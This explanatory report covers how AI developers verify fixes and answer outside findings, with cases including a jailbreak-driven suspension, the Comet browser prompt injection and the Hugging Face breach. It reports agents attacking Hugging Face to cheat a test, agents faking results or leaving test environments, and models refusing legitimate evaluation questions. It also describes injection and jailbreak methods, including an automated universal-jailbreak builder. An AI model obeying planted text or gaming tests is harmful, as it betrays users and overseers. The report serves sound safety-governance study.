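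Anthropic later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many of the weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models tested on the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

Katie Moussouris, the independent bug bounty specialist who criticised confidentiality agreements, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. She and more than 100 other security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

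The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence in the dispute. But Anthropic describes testing only the examples in Amazon's report. It does not mention trying the technique on harder targets, which would be the most direct way to check the government's claim about Mythos-level abilities.

Anthropic also described the finding more mildly than its own rules seem to warrant. In its first statement, it mentioned minor, previously known vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, and it later called the behaviour routine defensive work. However, in its list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, Anthropic rates finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk. The demonstration did little harm, since Haiku 4.5 could produce it too, but the classifiers apparently let through something Anthropic meant them to stop.

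All three organisations had interests beyond safety. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and had filed confidentially to go public. The administration had earlier put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Jacobs writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. This gave Amazon a financial reason not to exaggerate the flaw.

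A temporary restriction can be reasonable when nobody yet knows how serious a jailbreak is, but this one also took the model away from people who used it for work unrelated to security. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to a weaker model while both sides studied the report, much as it already did with biology. Officials might have replied that the reported technique got past the same classifiers that would have to recognise cybersecurity requests.

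The legal basis was uncertain too. The order relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, according to one specialist, the department had never used before. Other specialists told Reuters that export regulations do not cover remote use, which is how people use AI models.

The order also left Anthropic unsure what kind of fix would satisfy the government, because Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anyone who suspends a system, whether a government or the company's own safety team, should say what evidence would end the suspension.

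### What "over 99 per cent" means

Jacobs reports that Anthropic sent certain risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap. It then worked with the government on a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

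This figure covers one technique. It does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks, or what share of all harmful requests the classifiers stop. According to the subheading of Jacobs's article, the company claims that the safeguards block "nearly all known exploits", but Anthropic's actual claim was much narrower.

Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or whether they included reworded versions. A tester would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to be reasonably confident that the true block rate is above 99 per cent. At that rate, someone making 100 independent attempts would still have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one response. Monitoring makes repeated attempts harder, because a user who sets off the classifier dozens of times should attract attention.

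We can also learn little from the figure about how much harm the classifier prevents. The classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only the abilities that set Fable 5 apart.

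Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how, even before the suspension, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Filters that are too broad can therefore interfere with the outside testing that developers rely on.

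The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not publish the test results, so readers cannot tell how much the new classifier added. If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's opinion supports Anthropic's view that Amazon had found a narrow gap.

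Officials described the outcome differently. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Investor.bg's *Anthropic се споразумя с администрацията на Тръмп за възстановяване на достъпа* reports that officials told the Wall Street Journal they had wanted to remove the vulnerability, set up a procedure for avoiding similar problems and communicate more clearly.

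Anthropic made several commitments when it restored the model:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards so that others can test them
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry
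- to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

It also opened the cyber jailbreak channel described earlier and began drafting its severity scale with other companies. The promise to share new safeguards for testing is the most useful one for judging later fixes, because it gives people outside the company a chance to find gaps in the safeguards. Most of the commitments have no deadlines, and "quickly" could mean hours or weeks.

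### Joint government testing in 2025

A year earlier, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems under voluntary agreements. The testers worked directly with the people who built the fixes.

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. It found two software vulnerabilities that might have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it then combined the flaws with an agent hijack, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed the problem within one business day. The fix may have been fast because part of the attack relied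 on ordinary software bugs, which programmers can repair without retraining a model. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI retested the fix.

UK AISI spent months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Starting in May 2025, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI gave the testers versions of the model with some safeguards removed, showed them the reasoning of its monitoring models, and turned off the system that would have banned their accounts.

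UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI chose different fixes for different flaws. It changed the product in some cases, corrected how it enforced its policies in others, and gave its classifiers extra training where they were weak. UK AISI also found settings that let harmful content enter or leave the product without passing through moderation. More classifier training would not have solved that problem, because the content never reached the classifiers.

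According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms while developing the jailbreaks. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, so the improvement depends partly on those bans.

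Some of Anthropic's fixes went deeper. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, and found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two kinds of response:

- Anthropic patched weaknesses that let certain prompt injections past the classifiers, and improved its detection of disguised requests.
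- When the testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations from the standard detection methods, Anthropic restructured the safeguards. It judged that a patch would stop that one jailbreak but leave the underlying weakness.

The testers also built a system that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. This is a strong argument against relying on narrow patches, because a patch that stops only the original jailbreak may work only until such a system finds a variant that gets past it.

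Most of the detail in these accounts comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies for the specifics. Both companies had reason to present the work as a success, although they also disclosed serious failures. Redesign has not ended the problem, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

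### An incomplete fix in the Comet browser

In July 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave found a prompt injection flaw in Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity. When a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a page, text planted in the page could make the assistant take actions in the user's other accounts. In a demonstration, the assistant revealed enough information for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account.

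Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, give the dates of each step:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and introduces a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish |
| 13 August | Brave tests again, and the flaw appears fixed |
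| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| Later | Brave finds that Perplexity has still not fully fixed this kind of attack, and reports it again |

The speed of a first fix is a poor measure of success. Perplexity's first response took two days, but a company that closed the report on 27 July would have recorded a fast repair even though the flaw still existed. The original reporters caught the mistake a day later because they knew how the attack worked and had no reason to want the fix to pass.

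Brave's second test also missed a weakness, because a test covers only the attacks that the testers try. After trying more attacks, Brave discovered on 1 October that planted instructions could also reach the assistant through screenshots, PPC Land reports. In a follow-up quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Brave called the problem "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers.

Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing a similar assistant, so it benefited from the publicity. But it published the attack in enough detail for others to check, and its proposed remedies would also make its own product less convenient. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browser makers:

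- keep the user's instructions separate from the content of web pages
- check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for
- require the user's approval for sensitive actions, such as sending an email
- keep agent features apart from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as possible.

Separating instructions from content helps, but it cannot guarantee that the model will ignore the content, so the researchers want the browser to treat the model's output as unsafe even after that separation. Brave claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of its recommendations in the ChatGPT Atlas browser.

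### How to check a fix

Before testing, the company should write down what result counts as a pass. The email company expects 200 attacks a day and will accept one leak a day, so no more than 0.5 per cent of attacks may succeed. The check has five parts.

1. **Repeat the original finding.** Use the same prompt, product and settings as before the fix, and enough attempts to show that the rate is below the limit. For a limit of 0.5 per cent, that takes about 600 attempts with no successes, or more if some succeed. Staff should test the released product, since a fix that works on a test server may be missing from the phone app.
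2. **Test variants that the fixers have not seen.** Someone outside the team should write them, change the wording and language, and try every other route by which the same text could reach the model.
3. **Measure the harm to legitimate use.** Run harmless requests through the old and new versions and compare how often each one blocks, refuses or gives a worse answer.
4. **Have the reporter or another outsider retest.** The reporter knows the attack best. If she has no time or has a stake in the result, an independent tester can do it. The company should confirm in writing that its safe harbour covers the retest, and pay for the work if it can.
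5. **Add the case to the permanent tests.** Run the original attack, the variants and the harmless requests before every release. The email assistant's flaw apparently arrived with a new version of the model, and another new version could bring it back.

Here are illustrative results from the email company's retest of its new classifier. Before the fix, about 12 per cent of attacks succeeded.

| Test | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
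|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 6 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.3–1.3% |
| Rewordings that the fixers had seen | 10 in 500 | 2% | 1–4% |
| Rewordings that they had not seen | 18 in 200 | 9% | 6–14% |
| Same instructions in an attached file | 25 in 200 | 12.5% | 9–18% |

The result for the original attack looks good, although the interval extends above the company's limit of 0.5 per cent. The other rows show that the fix has mostly taught the classifier to recognise one attack. The fix gives no measurable protection against planted text in attachments, presumably because the classifier reads only the body of a message. If attackers switched to attachments, the company could expect about 25 leaks a day, as many as before the fix.

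The company could train the classifier on attachments too, but attackers might then find another route. It would do better to require the user's approval before the assistant sends mail to a new address. If the assistant sends 3,000 legitimate messages a day to new addresses, users would have to click 3,000 times a day, compared with about 10,000 for the classifier's false alarms. If users mistakenly approved one in 25 of the attackers' requests, about one leak a day would remain.

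The approval rule also has gaps. It would not stop an attacker the user had already written to, and it does not protect mail from deletion. The company should therefore keep the classifier and test the two safeguards together.

A company needs to test many harmless requests to detect a small increase in false alarms. If the rate doubled from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the company would need to test each version on about 4,700 harmless requests to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. An overall average can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 1 per cent of an AI product's requests come from security professionals, and a fix raises their false alarm rate from 5 to 15 per cent. The overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The company should therefore report results separately for the groups that a fix is most likely to affect.

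**Keeping the permanent tests useful.** If developers train a safeguard on every attack they know, as they often want to, they can't measure how it handles unfamiliar ones. They should keep some variants out of training and replace them when too many people have seen them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI used them both to improve its monitoring and to measure it. This shows whether the monitoring now catches those jailbreaks, but OpenAI would need fresh attacks to learn how well it handles unfamiliar methods.

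Automated systems can generate some of the attacks used to test a fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to look for attacks on the browser's agent so that the company can fix the flaws before criminals exploit them. Such a system can try far more variants than a human tester, but people still need to decide which routes and goals it should explore. If they leave out screenshots, it may never find a flaw there.

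## Answering recommendations from outside evaluators and investigators

Outside evaluators and investigators advise on whether a developer chose the right tests, drew the right conclusion and gave its safety staff enough authority. A retest can show whether a fix works, but it can't settle these questions. A recommendation is an argument, so it usually gives staff nothing to reproduce, unlike a flaw report. It may also be expensive to follow, rest on a misunderstanding or contradict another reviewer's advice. Developers can properly decline a recommendation if they give a reason that others can examine.

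### Four possible answers

Suppose an evaluator reviews the email company's work and makes four recommendations (an illustrative case, like the company itself).

| Answer | What the evaluator recommended | What the company should record |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Test attachments and calendar invitations before every release | The owner, the deadline and the evidence that will show the work is complete |
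| Accept in part | Ask the user before the assistant sends any message | The part it accepts (messages to new addresses), the part it rejects and the risk that remains |
| Defer | Redesign the assistant so that the component that reads mail cannot send it | The date of the decision, what the decision depends on and the protection in place until then |
| Decline | Delete all logs after seven days to protect users' privacy | The reason (staff need older logs to look for past leaks), who decided and what would change the decision |

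A developer that defers a recommendation should say when it will act, because otherwise it can in effect refuse without having to defend the refusal. If it declines, its reason should be specific enough for someone to prove wrong. For example, an evaluator can check the claim that staff found two earlier leaks in logs more than a week old, but can't check "not a priority".

The people whose work the evaluator criticised should draft the answer because they know the work best, but someone else should approve it. The company should then show the draft to the evaluator, who may correct a misunderstanding or withdraw the recommendation.

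### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI could not recall the models once they were released, so it wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if an attacker trained it further.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and cybersecurity tasks. The trained model still performed worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

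OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method as outside reviewers. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled as high urgency.

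METR wanted more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. In response, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and ran all the models again. It also built a similar test from 52 procedures that are not available online, so that models could not have seen the answers during training.

The model card gives reasons for declining three high-urgency recommendations.

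| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts and count the best one, in all evaluations | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating every test |
| Remove ProtocolQA from the tests that decide whether a model is High | The test has limits but gives a safety signal that no other test provides, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
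| Measure how much an open model would add by answering questions that closed models refuse | Closed models had already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would show little |

The second refusal is the most important. According to METR (2025), o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If a model had to pass all four to count as High, removing ProtocolQA would have made that rating more likely. OpenAI's reason is still plausible, especially since o3 also fell short of the expert threshold on the new test. But readers can't judge that reason without knowing how the tests combine into a rating.

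METR asked for that information. In the model card, OpenAI lists the request among the recommendations it implemented and says it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR counts the request as only partly addressed, because OpenAI described a "holistic process" without publishing clear criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical capability in advance, but it did not share them.

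### What the published list lets a reader check

Readers can confirm that the new biology test exists and that the paper contains the extra graphs and defines the attacker OpenAI had in mind. They can also judge the three refusals. But OpenAI does not list the other eight recommendations it did not adopt, so readers cannot tell from the card whether those were trivial.

The two accounts are also hard to reconcile. METR made 17 recommendations, 6 of them high-urgency. That leaves only 5 of the 22 for the other reviewers, but they would have had to supply 6 of the 12 high-urgency ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or the reviewers may have labelled them differently. METR also writes that OpenAI credited itself with adopting 9 of the 17, but METR's table shows 8. The disputed request for clear criteria could explain that difference. A numbered list giving each recommendation's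 author, urgency and answer would have prevented the confusion.

An adoption rate also depends on what reviewers are allowed to recommend. OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and ways of measuring the model's capabilities, and that staff could carry out within 14 business days. This kept the review useful for a release that was weeks away, but the adoption rate excludes recommendations that would have taken longer. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model.

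METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR complied, disclosed the edit and said its conclusions had not changed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a pilot review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, a draft of its internal review and written answers to METR's questions, and let METR interview key employees (METR, 2025). METR (2025) says both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

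Revising a report during the review corrects errors before they reach the public, but it can also hide what the reviewer found. If a developer quietly removes a weak argument and the reviewer then assesses the new text, readers will see only a good report and a favourable review. In March 2026, METR (2026) addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage, meaning a model's secret efforts to undermine its developer.

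METR did the same in May for a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report about models that automate research. METR (2026) recommends the original review because that version covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report as the updated review described, and promised another review if different changes affected its opinion. These changes to a written argument can make the case for safety more accurate without making the model any safer.

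METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low. According to a machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, the main disagreements were about the evidence. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would weaken Anthropic's assessment of their aims, and Anthropic may have missed some misbehaviour.

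For the sabotage review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and let METR see the passages it had cut from the public version. METR (2026) judged those cuts by criteria any outside reviewer could use: their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected the conclusions.

Redactions became a bigger problem later that year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most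 informative.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explaining the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

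This is a proper refusal because it gives a reason and admits the drawback of refusing. But safety and commercial reasons both favour secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell which decided the matter. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers how much they have to take on trust.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a cybersecurity test by coordinating an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

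The victim's announcement was therefore an outside report about OpenAI's systems, although it may not have looked like one at first. When another company reports an attack by AI agents, every developer that runs such agents should search its own logs for signs that its agents were involved.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Their findings appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37.

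The researchers had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If the three researchers had split the messages between them and read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per message.

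They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged were less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt later said that the agents' summaries were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The time limit may have affected the findings more than redactions did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

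After the investigation, METR recommended that AI companies track such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

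ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 cases that showed a "loss of control". Such a count depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident, so developers would need a common definition before anyone could compare their records.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the company's first response: a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning, and a delay to its largest planned training run that lasted until 28 August. OpenAI had announced both measures before the outside report appeared, so they cannot have been prompted by that report's recommendations.

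The September promises come closer to what METR wanted. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). None of this commits OpenAI to letting outsiders lead the next investigation. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum post of the findings, wanted companies to grant the kind of access that US air crash investigators have, or lawmakers to require it after serious incidents.

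### What makes outside advice worth having

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has named four things it looks for in an evaluator: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets similar minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in AEF-1, its standard for outside evaluations.

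Reviewers who see only a finished report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't find evidence the company omitted. To find that, they need the underlying records and a chance to question staff, preferably in private.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that OpenAI gave outside evaluators at most two to three weeks of continuous access for testing before a release. That may be enough time to run a set of tests, but not to understand how a company monitors its own models. The review should also finish early enough for the developer to act on it before release.

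**Freedom to publish.** As with confidentiality agreements for bug bounties, a developer should be able to keep dangerous details and trade secrets out of an evaluator's published report, but not embarrassing findings. The evaluator should also be free to tell readers when a redaction affects the conclusions.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Other evaluators need the income. A developer that pays them should agree in advance to pay the full fee whatever the findings, and avoid hinting at later contracts, because a favourable report can otherwise be worth much more to the evaluator than its fee.

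Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to carry out an evaluation and pays it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

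Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. The industry would still supply the money, but an evaluator that upset one company would not lose all its income.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period instead of testing a model from outside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, shortly before Altman's pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since started programmes. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's for Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

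| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
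| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators can tell readers about redactions they consider harmful. Anthropic's terms improved during negotiations. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, needs approval to publish, though Anthropic says it may relax this requirement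 afterwards.

OpenAI's terms also set tighter limits on publishing what employees say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are unclear, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but it also blocks the sort of information that interviews are best at uncovering.

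OpenAI's other three assessors have different tasks:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI runs on its models' behaviour after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

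Critics say this falls well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

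Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but any developer that wants candid interviews should tell staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and promise not to punish them for sharing it.

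### Friendly reviewers and reviewers who lack context

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks do not choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators, define the work and decide whether to invite them back. An evaluator that depends on this access may soften its criticism without being asked. The relationships can also become commercial, as when OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

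METR's record is some evidence that evaluators will report unfavourable facts about developers they work with repeatedly. Developers have often invited METR back, yet it told readers that OpenAI would not share its thresholds and that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Developers may have more influence over which questions an evaluator gets to ask. For example, METR could criticise how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but its remit did not cover the release.

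Developers worry, sometimes with reason, that outsiders will give bad advice because they don't know enough about the company. OpenAI turned down one recommendation about gpt-oss because its own past tests suggested that the proposed comparison would reveal little. An evaluator might also recommend a safeguard that the company tried and abandoned a year earlier.

A developer can largely make up for a reviewer's lack of context by opening its records and answering questions, as Anthropic did with METR's two dozen questions. If a developer declines a recommendation because the reviewer lacked context, it should say what the reviewer did not know and whether it had offered that information.

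The problem of friendly reviewers is harder for a company to solve by itself. Any reviewer its management picks will be open to the same suspicion, so someone else has to choose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the Risk Report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A smaller company could ask a major customer or its insurer to choose one reviewer from a list of qualified candidates, and give that reviewer the same access as the one the company picks.

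## Showing that feedback was acted on

Customers, insurers and regulators who want to know whether a developer acts on outside reports have to rely largely on evidence from the developer. The kinds of evidence below are in order from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer has a policy | Staff may not follow it |
| 2 | Staff logged the report | Nobody may have read it |
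| 3 | Someone recorded a decision | Nobody may have carried it out |
| 4 | The developer changed the system | The change may not work |
| 5 | The change passed a retest | The testers may have tried too few variants |
| 6 | An outsider confirmed the result | The outsider may have seen only part of the system |

Perplexity's first fix for the Comet browser counts as grade 4 evidence, and Brave found it incomplete a day later. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent within one business day is also grade 4, because OpenAI does not say whether anyone retested it. Piao and colleagues surveyed the disclosure policies of 264 companies and collected mostly grade 1 evidence.

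Many reports don't need to reach grade 6. If a developer declines a recommendation and gives a specific reason, grade 3 is enough, since there is no change to test. When a developer says it has fixed a serious flaw, an outsider should expect at least grade 5.

### What to record

Evidence about one report is often spread across places such as a bounty platform, a task tracker, a code repository and a folder of test results. A single record should link it all so that someone outside the team can follow the case from start to finish. Here is an example record for the email researcher's report.

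| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number, date and channel | R-017, received 2 March through the web form |
| Reporter | Independent researcher; allows the company to forward the report to its model supplier |
| Claim and original evidence | Planted text makes the assistant forward private mail; 6 successes in 50 attempts; test messages saved with a checksum |
| Version | Email assistant 4.2, supplier's February model |
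| Reproduction | 4 March: 7 successes in 60 attempts |
| Grade and reason | High: any stranger can send the attack, which could cause 24 leaks a day |
| Assumption affected | "The assistant does not obey text in incoming messages" is false |
| Decision | 5 March: the head of product orders a classifier and sets a limit of one leak a day |
| First change | 16 March: classifier released |
| First retest | 18 March: failed, with 25 successes in 200 attempts through attachments |
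| Second change | 30 March: the assistant asks the user before it sends mail to a new address |
| Second retest | 2 April: passed, with no mail sent to a new address without approval in 600 attempts; the researcher got the same result on 6 April |
| Residual risk | About one leak a day if users wrongly approve one request in 25; the head of security accepted this on 7 April |
| Closure | 8 April: confirmed fixed; staff told the researcher the same day |

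The failed retest is one of the most useful entries because it shows why the company needed a second change. If staff had overwritten it, the case would look like a single successful repair. The system should therefore let staff add entries but not edit or delete them. A correction, such as a new severity grade, gets its own entry with a name and a date.

Staff should also have to choose a reason when they close a case, because "closed" alone could mean almost anything. Five reasons cover most cases:

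- confirmed fixed, with the retest attached
- declined, with the reason and the person who decided
- not reproduced, with the number of attempts
- duplicate, with the number of the main record
- passed to another company, with proof that it received the report.

### Three success rates from one log

Suppose another developer receives 40 reports. Staff reproduce 24 of them and mark 18 as fixed. They retest 12 of the fixes, and 3 fail. The developer could truthfully publish any of these figures.

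| Claim | Calculation | What a reader would not know |
|---|---|---|
| "75% fixed" | 18 of 24 | Nobody retested six of the fixes, and three others failed |
| "50% fixed and retested" | 12 of 24 | Three of the retests failed |
| "37.5% confirmed fixed" | 9 of 24 | Some of the six untested fixes may work |

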